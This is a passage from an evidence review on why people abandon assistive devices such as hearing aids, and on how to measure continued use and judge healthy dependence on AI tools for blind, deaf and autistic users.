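The largest study of persistence uses records of battery orders instead of questionnaires or follow-up appointments. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives eligible veterans free hearing aids and batteries and records each order. A battery order should last six months if the veteran wears the aids full-time.

*A Measure of Long-Term Hearing Aid Use Persistence* (Zobay, Dillard and colleagues, 2021) counts a veteran as a persistent user two years after the fitting if they ordered batteries at least once in the previous 18 months. Naylor and colleagues applied this rule to 284,175 veterans whose aids the VA had ordered between April 2012 and October 2014. All were at least 50, had hearing loss, and were alive at the two-year mark. By this measure, 65.3% were still using their aids.

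| Comparison | Group with lower persistence | Group with higher persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | New users, 53.8% | Experienced users, 72.6% |
| Hearing loss | Mild, 51.0% | Profound, 79.7% |
| Age | 50–59, 50.8% | 90 and over, 73.1% |
| Marital status | Never married, 51.7% | Married, 68.3% |
| Race | Black, 47.0% | White, 66.6% |

A clinic's overall rate therefore depends on its mix of new and experienced users. In this sample, 39% were new users. If 61% had been new and each group's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen from 65% to 61% without any change in the aids or the care. Experienced users are also a selected group, because people who gave up their first aids are less likely to come back for another pair.

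Some of these gaps partly reflect other differences between the groups. Older veterans tend to have worse hearing, for example. After Naylor and colleagues adjusted for hearing loss, health and other factors, veterans aged 90 and over were about as likely to persist as those in their fifties. New users still had 44% lower odds of persisting than experienced ones.

Even with all these factors, the statistical model could not reliably predict who would stop. Its AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, was 0.69. For a randomly chosen pair of users, one who kept using the device and one who stopped, the model would rate the first as more likely to continue 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A clinic could use the results to decide which groups might need more support, but not to refuse someone an aid because the model predicted they would give it up.

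The battery rule can misclassify veterans in both directions. A veteran who ordered batteries seven months after the fitting and stopped wearing the aids a month later would still count as persistent at two years. A veteran who wore them less than a third of the time could make a six-month supply last more than 18 months and count as having stopped. Zobay and colleagues chose 18 months because the calculated rate rose quickly with shorter windows and slowly with longer ones. They regard the result as a plausible range rather than a single true rate.

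Many veterans who seemed to have stopped using their hearing aids ordered more batteries later. In the wider group of 731,213 veterans, *Electronic Health Records As a Platform for Audiological Research* reports that 63.3% of those alive at two years were persistent users, so 36.7% were not. Zobay and colleagues found that 39% of the non-persistent veterans ordered batteries at a later date. The remaining non-persistent veterans, about 22% of those alive at two years, had no later order in the records. If abandonment means lasting non-use, 22% may be a better estimate than 37%, although some veterans counted as persistent at two years will have stopped later.

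Only 20% of the veterans had a usable questionnaire on file. They placed an average of 3.5 battery orders over 38 months, compared with 3.1 for the others. This small difference suggests that a survey would overstate use.

The results may not apply directly to people buying AI hearing aids today. The sample was 98.4% male, the aids were free, and the data end in 2017. Battery orders also can't show whether people still use rechargeable aids. Zobay and colleagues suggest using follow-up appointments or data sent from the aids instead.

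### Where the 38% and 78% figures come from

Marcos-Alonso, Almeida-Ayerve and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids*, combined 21 studies of 12,696 people and concluded that 38% do not use their hearing aids. This figure measures something different from the 35% of veterans who were not persistent, although the two are close. The meta-analysis was meant to count people who returned their aids or kept them without using them. But one of its largest studies compared people who adopted aids with people who never did, and the meta-analysis counted 514 of that study's 732 people (70%) as rejections. At the other extreme, it counted 81 of 1,318 (6%) from a study of returned aids.

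Studies also differed in how much wear counted as use. Marcos-Alonso and colleagues report that a British study found 10% non-use, but in their own table they count 296 of the study's 1,023 participants (29%) as rejecting their aids. The British researchers had grouped people by hours of daily use, so the 29% probably includes people who wore their aids a little.

Because the studies differ so much, the average depends on the method of calculation. Combining all participants in the 21 studies gives about 50% non-use. The meta-analysis gives 38% because its method weights studies almost equally when their results vary widely. This reduces the influence of the largest studies, some of which had very high non-use. The margin of error, 29% to 47%, applies only to this average. Given the variation between studies, non-use in another clinic could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about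 80%. Marcos-Alonso and colleagues warn of a high risk of bias and say that the average may not describe any particular group.

The claim that people abandon "up to 78%" of hearing aids has even weaker support. Barak Ventura and colleagues call it a contemporary rate and credit the 2005 edition of Marcia Scherer's book *Living in the State of Stuck*. Petrie and colleagues credit the 1996 edition and a 1999 conference paper by Martin and McCormack, so the figure is at least a quarter of a century old. Neither of the teams citing it explains who was studied, what counted as abandonment, or how long after the fitting it was measured. "Up to" means that 78% is the highest rate reported, not a typical one. It is far above the 29.3% that Phillips and Zhao found across many kinds of device in 1993.

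Jiménez-Arberas and Díez (2021), in *Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices and Other Technologies*, repeat the 78% figure but found a much lower rate. They contacted hearing aid users in Spain after a year, and 25 of 127 (20%) had stopped using their aids. The study had begun with 137 hearing aid users, and they explain only one of the ten missing cases, a death. If the other nine had all stopped, the rate would be 25%. These people were already using their aids when the study began, so the result is weak evidence about new users, who may be more likely to stop.

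The low end of published rates, 17%, is for low-vision devices such as magnifiers, measured three months after a clinic supplied them. The 17% and 78% rates are for different devices and may be based on different definitions and timings, so they don't show that one kind of device is more than four times as likely to fail its users.

### What is known about AI tools

There is hardly any comparable evidence for AI tools. Barak Ventura and colleagues say that blind people may abandon apps at least as often as hearing aids are abandoned, but describe the evidence as anecdotal. The two works they cite for this concern phone apps in general and apps for mental health and lifestyle. *Sovereignty of the Apps* (2016) notes that companies analysing app use commonly reported that 80% of users stopped using an app. But people download many ordinary apps out of curiosity, and a blind person may have a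 much stronger reason to keep an app that reads their post.

Barak Ventura and colleagues propose measuring how many people still use an AI tool after 30, 90 and 365 days, alongside errors, safety incidents and training time. No study of an AI visual description tool appears to have published the 30-, 90- and 365-day figures yet. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a review of smart glasses, still lists long-term adoption among the outcomes evaluations should measure.

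Several studies have followed people's use of AI tools, but their designs prevent them from measuring how many stop. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) collected usage logs and daily surveys from people with low vision who were testing a navigation app. If participants used the app too little in a week, the researchers extended the study until those participants had used it enough. That provided plenty of experiences to ask about, but it removed the low use that might have predicted abandonment.

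*Say It My Way* kept its diary study short because Be My AI could not remember users' preferences, and repeating them for longer would have tired participants. One participant wanted Be My AI to remember that they always needed to know the colour and marbling of meat. In daily life, the same fatigue might make people stop using the tool, and a short study would miss that.

*Interacting with Alexa* (2026) reports a longer study, a nine-month case study of voice assistant use in Down syndrome. It recorded roughly 600 to 850 interactions in most months, with no gradual decline. Use stopped during an interruption, then reached its highest level when the device came back. A rule that allows only short breaks could have counted this interruption as abandonment. The study shows that sustained use is possible, but a case study cannot show how common it is.

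An older trial of OrCam's wearable camera shows why researchers need to ask people who stop using a device what they use instead. *Artificial vision* reports that 17 of 20 people with inherited eye disease did not continue using the camera after the trial. Common reasons were its price and already having similar tools, such as Seeing AI. Some of the 17 may therefore have rejected one AI tool while continuing to use another. Petrie and colleagues describe replacement by something better as a good kind of abandonment.

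Companies could use logs to measure how many people keep using an assistive device, as studies of other AI tools have done. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that 13.7% of people who tried an AI programming tool used it 30 days later. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that 10% of first-time users came back if the tool failed with an error, compared with 53% after a successful first use.

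These rates may not carry over to assistive tools. A scientist can go back to an ordinary search engine, but a blind person may have no alternative to fall back on. The research tools also failed in obvious ways. A description app that makes believable mistakes may lose no users, so high retention could reflect either good performance or undetected errors.

### Tools kept for rare but important tasks

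App retention figures can also leave out people who never stopped using the app. Some companies count only the people who open an app on a particular day, such as the thirtieth after they installed it. Others count anyone who has opened it within a recent period. If a person still uses the app whenever they need it, and has a chance *p* of needing it on any day, the chance that they open it at least once in *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows how often each measure would count such a person.

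| How often the person needs the app | On one particular day | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Once a week | 14% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Once a month | 3% | 64% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Four times a year | 1% | 28% | 63% | 98% |

Suppose a blind person has a helper for most reading but uses an app about four times a year, when a new medicine arrives and nobody is home. A 30-day measure would usually record that person as having stopped. A company that relied on this measure might remove the medicine feature because so few people seemed to use it, even though those few might have no good alternative.

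A longer window solves this problem, but it takes longer to detect that someone has really stopped. With a one-year window, a person who gave up the app in January would count as a user until the following January. The 18-month window for battery orders has the same drawback.

Retention also doesn't measure which functions people still use. The person who stopped trusting AI with medicine directions after the ointment error could still open the same app every day to sort tins, and would count as a fully retained user.

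A better measure would start from the occasions when people needed help. Researchers could ask users each month when they last had to read a medicine label and how they did it. Someone who had two new medicines in six months and used the app to read both labels relied on it every time, even though they opened it on only two days. If they asked a neighbour both times, they had stopped using the app for that purpose, however often they opened it for something else. The hearing aid questionnaire that asks about particular activities already works in much this way. People would still have to remember what they did, so researchers could check the app's logs for the occasions when people say they used it.

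## Finding out why people stop and what helps them continue

To decide what to change, makers and clinics need to know why people stop using a device, not only how many do. For the often-cited *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment* (1993), Phillips and Zhao surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen, obtained and used their devices. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices, most often in the first year or after five years of use. They were significantly more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion in choosing it, if it was easy to get, if it performed poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed.

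This kind of survey cannot prove that any of the four factors made people stop using their devices. Someone who gave up a wheelchair may remember being ignored at the clinic more vividly than someone who likes theirs. The 29.3% also counts devices rather than people, so a person who tried five devices and kept one added four abandonments to the total. *Abandonment of assistive products* (2018) found a lower rate, 19.38%, among users of one rehabilitation centre, but that may be because its patients differed from the people in the 1993 survey. The 1993 survey also predates smartphones, so it is unclear how far the four factors apply to a free AI app that anyone can install in a minute.

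### Whether the user had a say

A clinician can measure a person's hearing or grip, but the person knows better where they would use a device, who would see it and whether they want it. Barak Ventura and colleagues cite several studies in which involving users in the choice of device helped them continue using it. Some later papers repeat earlier findings about user preferences without adding new evidence. For example, Riemer-Reiss and Wacker, in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, list ignored preferences as a cause of abandonment but credit Phillips and Zhao for it. Their own survey recorded 51 devices that 53 US students had abandoned, but did not test why.

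Ritter, Barker and Scharp (2020), in *Using attribution theory to explore the reasons adults with hearing loss …*, interviewed 20 Americans who described themselves as hearing-aid non-users. One woman, called Carmen in the paper, left a hearing test thinking she had done very well. The professional told her that she needed hearing aids and that his wife had a similar loss but refused to wear hers. Carmen's story ended with him saying, without asking her opinion, that he knew she wouldn't wear them either.

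That opinion can include how a device makes a person feel about themselves. Hocking (1999) argues that abandonment also depends on whether people see themselves as disabled, but that therapists had mostly treated it as a problem of skill or confidence and tried to prevent it with training and follow-up. *Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment* reports that Verza and colleagues found that patients' non-acceptance accounted for 30.3% of the reasons for abandoning or not using a device. In *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, a survey of 501 people, one worker worried that such tools would "show my boss that I was clearly autistic".

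A free AI app should do well on this factor because the user chooses it and, on a phone, it looks like any other app. But updates may later change the app the user chose. One autistic participant stopped using a tool partly because updates had made it less user-friendly. A respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind survey by Silverman and colleagues described an update to a screen reader and voice assistant as "extremely stressful" because it had involved an emergency.

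Institutions also choose apps for people. In *Minor Resistance*, Hsueh, Van Dusen and colleagues (2025) interviewed a speech-language pathologist who said that school districts typically offer children an iPad with one of two communication apps, usually because of cost. A child who stops using that app had no more say in choosing it than a patient who is prescribed a wheelchair.

### Devices that are easy to get

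People more often abandon devices that were easy to get, probably because a difficult process discourages people who only half want the device.

Suppose 100 people are interested in a device. Forty have a strong need for it, and 90% of them would keep it. The other 60 are curious, and 20% of them would keep it. If everyone can get the device easily, 52 people give it up. If paperwork stops ten of the people with a strong need and 55 of the curious ones from getting it, 35 people get the device and seven give it up. The abandonment rate falls from 52% to 20%, but the number of people who keep the device also falls, from 48 to 28.

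In practice, paperwork may favour families with the stamina to persist rather than those with the greatest need. Hsueh and colleagues studied a Seattle non-profit that helps disabled people and their families, mostly immigrants, refugees and people of colour on low incomes. A case manager there described parents who had waited so long for a communication device that they said, "I'm done. If it doesn't happen, good." Another family waited five months for an iPad for their son, with little news, until a specialist stepped in. Families who give up at this stage don't appear in abandonment figures, because they never received a device.

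This factor predicts that people will abandon many free apps, mostly with little loss. Someone who installs three description apps, compares them and keeps the best has abandoned two-thirds of them and lost perhaps an hour. Giving up a pair of hearing aids costs much more. Ritter and colleagues put the average US price at $3,500. Barak Ventura and colleagues write that insurers may also see abandoned devices as waste and refuse to fund later ones.

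Barak Ventura and colleagues hypothesize that the rapid release of cheap AI tools will increase both adoption and abandonment. They also cite research linking abandonment to relying on several devices at once and seeing limited value in each. Having many half-learned apps on a phone might have the same effect. The maker of a free app should therefore worry less about its overall abandonment rate than about how many people needed the app and stopped using it anyway.

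### Needs that change

According to Petrie and colleagues, changes in users' needs were the factor most strongly associated with abandonment in the 1993 survey. They distinguish permanent changes, such as worsening sight, from temporary ones, such as a tremor that new medication will control, and fluctuating ones, such as spelling that gets worse when a dyslexic person is tired. A device that is hard to adjust can fail in all these cases. Petrie and colleagues also repeat an older warning against the "myth" that a user's requirements need to be assessed only once.

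Later studies support this factor but show how hard it is to isolate. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* reports on ten stroke survivors. Nine had used standing frames in hospital, but none used one after going home. Some had recovered enough not to need one, but frames were also expensive and too bulky for a home, and one person still needed a frame but couldn't get one. The records combine these reasons, so nobody can tell how many of the nine would have stopped because of recovery alone.

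Some people stop using a device because they no longer need it. In the survey of autistic adults, 99 people gave a usable reason for giving up a technology. Fifty-seven blamed the technology, and 42 had outgrown it or wanted to manage without it. One person had used a tool to practise eye contact and social behaviour, and stopped after learning what they could from it.

An AI app can adapt to some changes better than a magnifier, because the company can add larger text or a new function without the user buying anything. Other changes, such as hearing loss in a blind user, are harder to accommodate. Liu and colleagues designed a touchable map with a blind person in their seventies who had also begun to lose their hearing. An app that only speaks would suit this person less and less as their hearing declined. The map marks places with vibration as well as sound and speech, partly because the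 co-designer warned against assuming that all blind people have the same remaining senses.

People who install an app on their own have no clinician to reassess them. The app could ask every few months whether its voice, speed and level of detail still suit them, and offer to change the settings.

### What hearing-aid users say

There is more evidence on poor performance as a reason for stopping for hearing aids than for AI apps. In *Association between the home-to-healthcare center distance and hearing aid abandonment*, a study of 455 older adults, 81 had stopped using their aids. Those 81 could choose more than one reason for stopping from a list.

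| Reason for stopping | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Noisy situations were disturbing | 42.5% |
| Little or no benefit | 26.3% |
| Poor fit and comfort | 25.0% |
| Difficult to use | 23.8% |
| Poor sound quality | 18.8% |
| Side effects such as itching or pain | 15.0% |
| No need | 12.5% |

Makers of AI hearing aids most want to solve the problem of noise, so their aids might help some people who would otherwise stop wearing one to continue. This hasn't been tested, because the Stanford study of Starkey's aid was too short to show who would stop. Better software also wouldn't help people who stop because the earpiece hurts.

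A list of reasons can also leave out the real one. Ritter and colleagues let people tell their stories in their own way, and heard about cost, embarrassment, forgetfulness and distrust of the professional. Two women had put off getting hearing aids because of more urgent events, a death in the family and treatment for ovarian cancer. Half of the 20 people had never used hearing aids beyond a trial period, so many of these are reasons for not starting rather than for stopping.

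Some people who had worn hearing aids stopped so gradually that no single event explains it. One man, Anthony, found background noise harder to bear as his hearing got worse. He began by taking his aids out while his wife was cooking, then wore them only when he had something important to hear. Asking him for the date he stopped, or for one cause, would have missed most of this.

Continued use is also linked to whether wearers feel they need a hearing aid. *Examining the Use and Benefits of Low-/Mild-Gain Hearing Aids in Service Members* found that people who reported no significant hearing difficulty were more likely to have stopped wearing their aids, regardless of their hearing test results. Marcos-Alonso and colleagues conclude that awareness of needing an aid and greater hearing loss promote use, but they add that the studies they combined are too varied and open to bias to establish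 causes objectively.

People who are disappointed by a device do not always give it up. In *Living with age-related hearing loss and insights for hearing care*, some people stopped wearing their hearing aids because words remained unclear, but even people who didn't regularly wear theirs carried them and spare batteries "just in case".

### Do errors make people quit?

A hearing-aid wearer can hear that a restaurant is too loud, but many AI errors are harder to notice. The best-known evidence that errors make people stop relying on a system comes from sighted people who could see every mistake. In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants could tie their pay to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also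 seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Blind people who use a description app should be less likely to quit than these participants, because they often have no human alternative and don't find out about many of the errors. If people quit because of the errors they notice, they may even quit the better tool. Suppose one app gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users notice 8 of the errors, while another gets 20 wrong but its errors are so believable that users notice only 6. Users of the first app would have more reason to quit, even though it makes half as many errors.

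Where an error happens probably matters too. Indoor navigation aids often make errors that engineers cannot eliminate, and *Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016) surveyed 41 blind people about what makes an aid acceptable anyway. A follow-up by the same research team, Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues' *Embracing Errors* (2017), studied how the context of use affects blind people's acceptance of such errors. If an aid is three metres out in a shop, its user has to search a little, but the same error at the top of a staircase could cause a fall. It would be reasonable to keep using the aid in the shop but not near the stairs.

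But people may be wrong about how they would react. Some respondents said they would put a navigation aid away after an error, without deciding whether the aid was at fault. A blind person who is already lost in a hospital might keep it on.

Usage records show what people actually did. In the 2026 study of AI research tools described earlier, first-time users came back far less often if the tool had failed with an error. An early, obvious failure therefore predicts that people will leave, at least where they have many alternatives. The difference may overstate the error's effect, because people with unusual or badly formed requests may be more likely to trigger an error and less likely to return.

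Other people carry on after errors that hurt them. In the American Foundation for the Blind survey, 197 voice assistant users, 121 of them disabled, described harmful mistakes. One person's assistant had misheard a text message and sent profanity to a colleague. All 197 still used some form of AI, but the survey included only people who used AI at least occasionally, so it missed anyone who had given it up entirely. It therefore shows that some people continue after a harmful error, but not what share do.

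### Giving up one task

The person whose app misread the directions on an ointment did not give up the app, but said they would stop using AI to read package directions ("for now I will NOT be using AI for these tasks") and would confirm with a human. Another respondent used AI to read tax forms that their screen reader could not handle. A human check found mistakes that would have caused serious trouble with the tax authorities.

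Both responses are more precise than uninstalling the app. The ointment error is strong evidence about how reliably the app reads medicine directions, but weak evidence about how reliably it reads soup tins. Someone who gave up the app would lose its help with tins, mail and clothes because it failed at a different task.

Researchers could ask what people have stopped using the app for, what happened just before they stopped, what they do instead, and what would make them try again. Asking only "Do you still use the app?" would miss people who have given it up for some tasks but not others. The remedy depends on the answers. If the app misread a label, the company needs to improve its reading or warn users about such labels. If the user has found a neighbour who enjoys helping, there may be nothing to fix.

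The words "for now" matter because AI tools improve quickly. A person who gave up AI for medicine directions in 2025 based that decision on a model the company may since have replaced. Without a new test, the decision could turn into disuse. The person could try the new version on a few old packages whose directions they already know, and return to it only with the human check still in place.

### What a plan and a reminder did for hearing-aid use

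Some people stop without deciding to. Ritter and colleagues interviewed a man who took his hearing aids everywhere but forgot to put them in. *Evaluation of the I-PLAN Intervention to Promote Hearing Aid Use* tested two cheap remedies for forgetting on 240 first-time users at an English hospital, all of whom had received free aids and the usual care.

Everyone got a card about the benefits of wearing the aids and the drawbacks of not wearing them. A random half also got a prompt, an instruction to use the hearing-aid box as a reminder, for example by leaving it beside the bathroom mirror. Independently, half got a form for writing a plan: "When I …, then I will wear my hearing aid(s)." This produced four groups of 60. After six weeks, audiologists downloaded the hours of use from the aids, and participants reported how much of the time they wore them in situations where they had trouble hearing.

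| Materials received | Logged use per day | Reported use in difficult situations |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 7.0 hours | 73.0% |
| Information and prompt | 8.5 hours | 70.8% |
| Information and plan | 8.5 hours | 86.7% |
| Information, prompt and plan | 6.9 hours | 75.9% |

In the logs, the plan and the prompt each seemed to add 1.5 hours of use when given alone, and nothing when given together. The researchers' test supports the idea that the effect of one depended on the other (p = 0.03). It does not establish that a plan alone adds 1.5 hours, because use varied so much between people that this difference has a margin of error of about two hours either way. Across the whole trial, people with a plan averaged 7.7 hours and people without one averaged 7.8.

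The participants' own reports favour the plan more clearly. People who had written one reported wearing their aids 81% of the time in difficult situations, compared with 72% for the rest. People who got the prompt reported less use than people who didn't, 73% against 80%. The researchers suspect that people relied on the box to remember for them, or that they found it an unwelcome reminder of ageing. Neither explanation fits the logs, which show that people with only the prompt wore their aids as long as any other group did.

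The two measures may disagree because they cover different things. A person could wear the aids all day at home but take them out in a noisy pub, so logged use would be high and reported use low. People who had written a plan might also have been reluctant to admit breaking it.

The trial provides almost no evidence about abandonment. Only four of the 207 people who returned the questionnaire said they never wore their aids in difficult situations, and six weeks is too short to show who will stop within a year. The group that got everything showed no gain, which is consistent with an earlier trial in which audiologists delivered the information, prompt and plan together and found no improvement over standard care. A clinic could reasonably offer the written plan, which costs almost nothing, but should not assume that adding a reminder will make it work better.

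A similar plan might suit an AI app that someone needs only occasionally. A person who uses the app four times a year would find a daily notification a nuisance, but they could decide, "When a new medicine arrives, I will photograph the label by the window and then call my sister." This ties the check to the use, so the person doesn't have to remember it separately. Nobody appears to have tested such plans with AI tools.

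### Matching the tool to the person

A reminder helps only if the device is worth wearing. The psychologist Marcia Scherer developed the Matching Person and Technology model to improve the original choice of device. As Hsueh and colleagues describe it, the model holds that people adopt a device that suits their needs, values and social surroundings, and abandon one that doesn't. The rival Technology Acceptance Model focuses on whether people find a technology useful and easy to use, and whether they intend to use it.

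The difference affects what an adviser would ask. Suppose a blind student finds a description app accurate and simple. The acceptance model would predict that they will use it. An adviser concerned with matching would also ask about anything that could keep the student from using it, such as being unable to listen to descriptions during a lecture, not wanting to point a phone at the board, or having a classmate who already describes the slides.

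The survey of autistic adults gives the idea some support. When 426 people explained how satisfied they were with their technology, the most common theme was how well it matched their needs, which appeared in 221 answers. But after someone abandons a device, it is always possible to say that the match was poor. To test the idea, researchers would need to score the match before people received their devices, then check whether the score predicted who stopped. Predicting who will stop is difficult. Even with data on hearing, health and experience, the statistical model for US veterans was only moderately better than guessing.

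Most people have no one to match them with assistive technology. In the same survey, 87% had never received any service to help them get or use it, and only nine of the 501 had received help with both. Users of free AI apps do the matching themselves, by trial and error.

### How people learn to use AI

They also mostly teach themselves to use AI. Silverman and colleagues asked their 1,735 respondents how they had learned and how they would prefer to learn, letting them choose several answers.

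| Way of learning | Had used it | Would prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| By trying AI out alone | 92% | – |
| Videos | 36% | – |
| A friend or colleague | 24% | – |
| An online course | 9% | 37% |
| Training at work | 9% | 26% |

Silverman and colleagues do not report the missing figures for the whole sample. Disabled and nondisabled people had similar preferences, but 10% of disabled people had met an accessibility barrier while learning, compared with 4% of nondisabled people. One blind or low-vision respondent described a training session at their school in which the trainer showed everything on a screen at the front of the room.

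Users can learn an app's buttons well by experimenting alone, but this is a poor way to learn how often the app is wrong, because nobody tells them about the errors they miss. A useful course would let people practise checking the app on photographs with known answers, including some that it misreads convincingly. Barak Ventura and colleagues cite several studies in which training and follow-up were critical for continued use, and note that many apps come with neither.

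The survey cannot show whether training keeps people using AI, because everyone surveyed still used it. Good training might reduce use for some tasks. Someone who learns that an app often confuses similar medicines may stop using it for medicines, and a company that judged the training by retention would count this as a failure.

### When stopping is a reasoned response

Matching and training are both meant to get people to use the device. Hsueh and colleagues object to this aim, arguing that researchers treat use as a sign that a device fits and non-use as a problem to solve, when people may be responding sensibly to pressure from schools, hospitals and insurers. Over eight months, they observed 12 consultations at the Seattle non-profit and interviewed staff and 13 families, most of whom had an autistic child who did not speak.

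A family's 22-year-old son communicated at home with gestures, signs and picture cards. He found the iPad slow because he had to search for each icon. He used it mainly with teachers and other students, who didn't understand his signs, and his mother would have preferred the school to provide a sign-language interpreter. Logs from the iPad would show that he hardly used it at home. A designer might respond with better icons, but the son needed the iPad mostly because the school hadn't provided an interpreter.

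Another mother thought the iPad her three-year-old had from school worked very well, but she let him use it at home only under her constant supervision, because he might bite it and the school might charge her. She said she would be more relaxed if she had bought it herself. A single mother turned down the loan of a weighted vest because forgetting to return it could cost her money, and she already had enough to keep track of.

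Families also used devices against professional advice. The mother of a nine-year-old girl with Down syndrome had seen her daughter's speech improve with a communication device. When the speech therapist stopped using it, the mother borrowed one to use at home without confronting the therapist.

These cases are good evidence that asking whether a device suits its user can miss the reason it goes unused. They can't show how common such reasons are, because all the families came through one organisation, where one of the researchers worked as the technology specialist. The interviews also relied almost entirely on parents, though in two of them a child was present and answered simple yes/no questions. A parent's decision to put the iPad away may be reasonable given the risk of a bill and still leave the child with less chance to speak.

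Hsueh and colleagues therefore want designers to "lower the cost of choice" instead of maximising use. For the mother who feared a bill, that could mean a loan agreement that covers accidental damage. For the young man with the iPad, it could mean accepting that he uses it only with people who don't know his signs, without setting a target for daily use. Hsueh and colleagues also suggest plain guides to funding rules and a shared catalogue of cheap adaptations. One father in their study, tired of waiting for an approved device, had adapted an Xbox controller for his son's finger exercises.

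They are sceptical of training as a general solution, because somebody has to provide it. The speech-language pathologist they interviewed already spent unpaid hours on applications for device funding. Recommending that "users should receive training" will do little for these families unless the recommendation specifies who will give the training, in which language, and who will pay for the trainer's time.

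An AI app that made choosing easy would let people switch off one function, take a break or leave without losing their saved information, and delete the photographs they had shared. When people left, the company could ask what was wrong with the app and also whether they would use it if they owned the phone, faced no penalty for mistakes and had no one checking how often they used it. If they said yes, that would suggest a problem with the terms on which they got the app. Otherwise, the company would have reason to look again at the app or accept that they don't want it.

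## Telling useful dependence from harmful dependence

A user can sensibly give up a tool or be harmed by keeping one. Dependence is not itself a harm, since a wheelchair user depends on the chair all day and is far better off with it. Yet people who worry about harm from AI tools tend to warn that users will become dependent on them.

Some disability scholars also question whether independence should be the only goal. *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (Bennett, Brady and Branham, 2018) proposes interdependence as a complement, and emphasises that people often create access together and that disabled people contribute more to this than others recognise. A blind cook and a sighted friend might make dinner together, with the friend reading the labels and the cook supplying the recipe and most of the skill. Counting the labels the cook can read alone would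 be a poor way to judge that arrangement.

*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) reviewed 90 papers and found that researchers often equated autonomy with doing things alone, although a person can also exercise autonomy by choosing to have help. Someone who travels alone in a powered wheelchair still relies on paved roads, electricity and repairs. *Fluid Independence* (2026) reports interviews with 55 powered-wheelchair users, who had an average of 8.7 hours of help a day. None of them would count as independent if independence meant managing without help.

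Jang, Carrington and Begel use "dependence" only for cases where others set the terms and the disabled person cannot negotiate or refuse them. By this definition, someone who directs their own carers all day may not be dependent. Someone who lives alone with a device may be dependent if its maker can switch it off.

This definition covers lost control well but leaves out other harms. A blind person can choose an app freely, control every setting and still take the wrong dose because the app gave a believable misreading. Harmful dependence is better defined as reliance that leaves a person worse off through unnoticed errors, lost skills, lost alternatives or lost control over their own actions. The comparison is with what the person could realistically have done instead.

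### Five questions for judging a case

1. **Would the user notice a serious error?** They need to notice it before it does harm.
2. **Is there a fallback?** It has to be available when the tool fails. An interpreter whom the clinic must book a week ahead cannot help a patient whose captions have just stopped.
3. **Is the user losing skills they still need?** Losing a skill matters little if the person will never need it again.
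4. **Who can withdraw or change the tool?** A cane belongs to its user, but a company can switch off an app.
5. **Does the user keep the final say?** They should be able to refuse or correct an output before it takes effect.

| Question | Blind traveller with an AI guide and a cane | Deaf patient relying on automatic captions at a medical appointment | Autistic worker asking a chatbot for social advice |
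|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a serious error? | Often, if it concerns an obstacle within the cane's reach | Often not, if the wrong sentence reads normally | Perhaps only after a conversation goes badly |
| Has a fallback? | Cane, knowledge of the route, passers-by | Written notes, or an interpreter if the clinic has arranged one | A trusted friend or job coach, though many people have neither |
| Losing needed skills? | Cane skills stay in use; memory for routes might fade | Lip-reading might fade with less practice | Some users report that they can no longer write messages alone |
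| Who can withdraw or change it? | The app's maker, though the cane remains | The caption company or the clinic | The chatbot company, or an employer that blocks it |
| Keeps the final say? | Yes, the traveller decides when to move | In part, because the patient decides on the basis of the captions | Yes, if they can judge and reject the advice |

The traveller's case looks best because the cane and the app have different weaknesses. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), blind users of Be My AI said the app can identify obstacles a little way off but may miss hazards close by, which a cane can find. One user called AI "not a replacement for our mobility skills". The cane can't help if the app misreads a crossing signal, so the traveller still has to listen to the traffic.

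The patient's answers are inferences from how captions fail elsewhere. If the captions drop the "not" from "do not stop taking these tablets", the sentence still makes sense, and the patient may agree to something the doctor never recommended. The patient could repeat the instructions back so the doctor can catch errors, and ask for the dose in writing. The clinic's decisions matter as much as the software. If it stops booking interpreters because it has bought captions, the patient loses the fallback, and useful dependence can become harmful even though the captions are as accurate as before.

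### Autistic workers and chatbots

In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic people asked a GPT-4 chatbot and a human posing as another chatbot about their own communication problems at work. Nine preferred GPT-4, and the same nine wanted to keep using it. To check whether GPT-4's longer, faster answers explained this, the researchers matched their length and speed to the human's for the last five participants, who still rated GPT-4 higher.

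Participants liked the chatbot's clear, step-by-step answers, speed and privacy. Five had felt they had nobody to turn to for this kind of help, and one had stopped asking her husband because his reactions were hurtful. Seven said they would make the chatbot their main source of advice. Two others hesitated because they wanted to resolve conflicts in their own voice.

A counsellor who trains autistic students for work then spent two and a half hours reviewing the conversations. She found much of the general advice similar to her own, and called a suggestion to keep written records of a conflict "perfect". But she found other advice misleading. The chatbot told one person to be approachable without explaining how, and it often treated non-autistic habits such as eye contact as easy. It also tended to give advice as if conversations would go well, so a worker who followed its suggestions on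 asking for accommodations might not know what to do if the supervisor refused.

Participants rated how helpful the advice seemed, while the counsellor predicted what would happen if participants followed it. The study did not follow anyone back to work to check those predictions. It also relied on one counsellor and a model that OpenAI has since replaced. A better test would record what people asked, what they did with the advice and how the conversation went, and would compare the chatbot with the help they could otherwise get.

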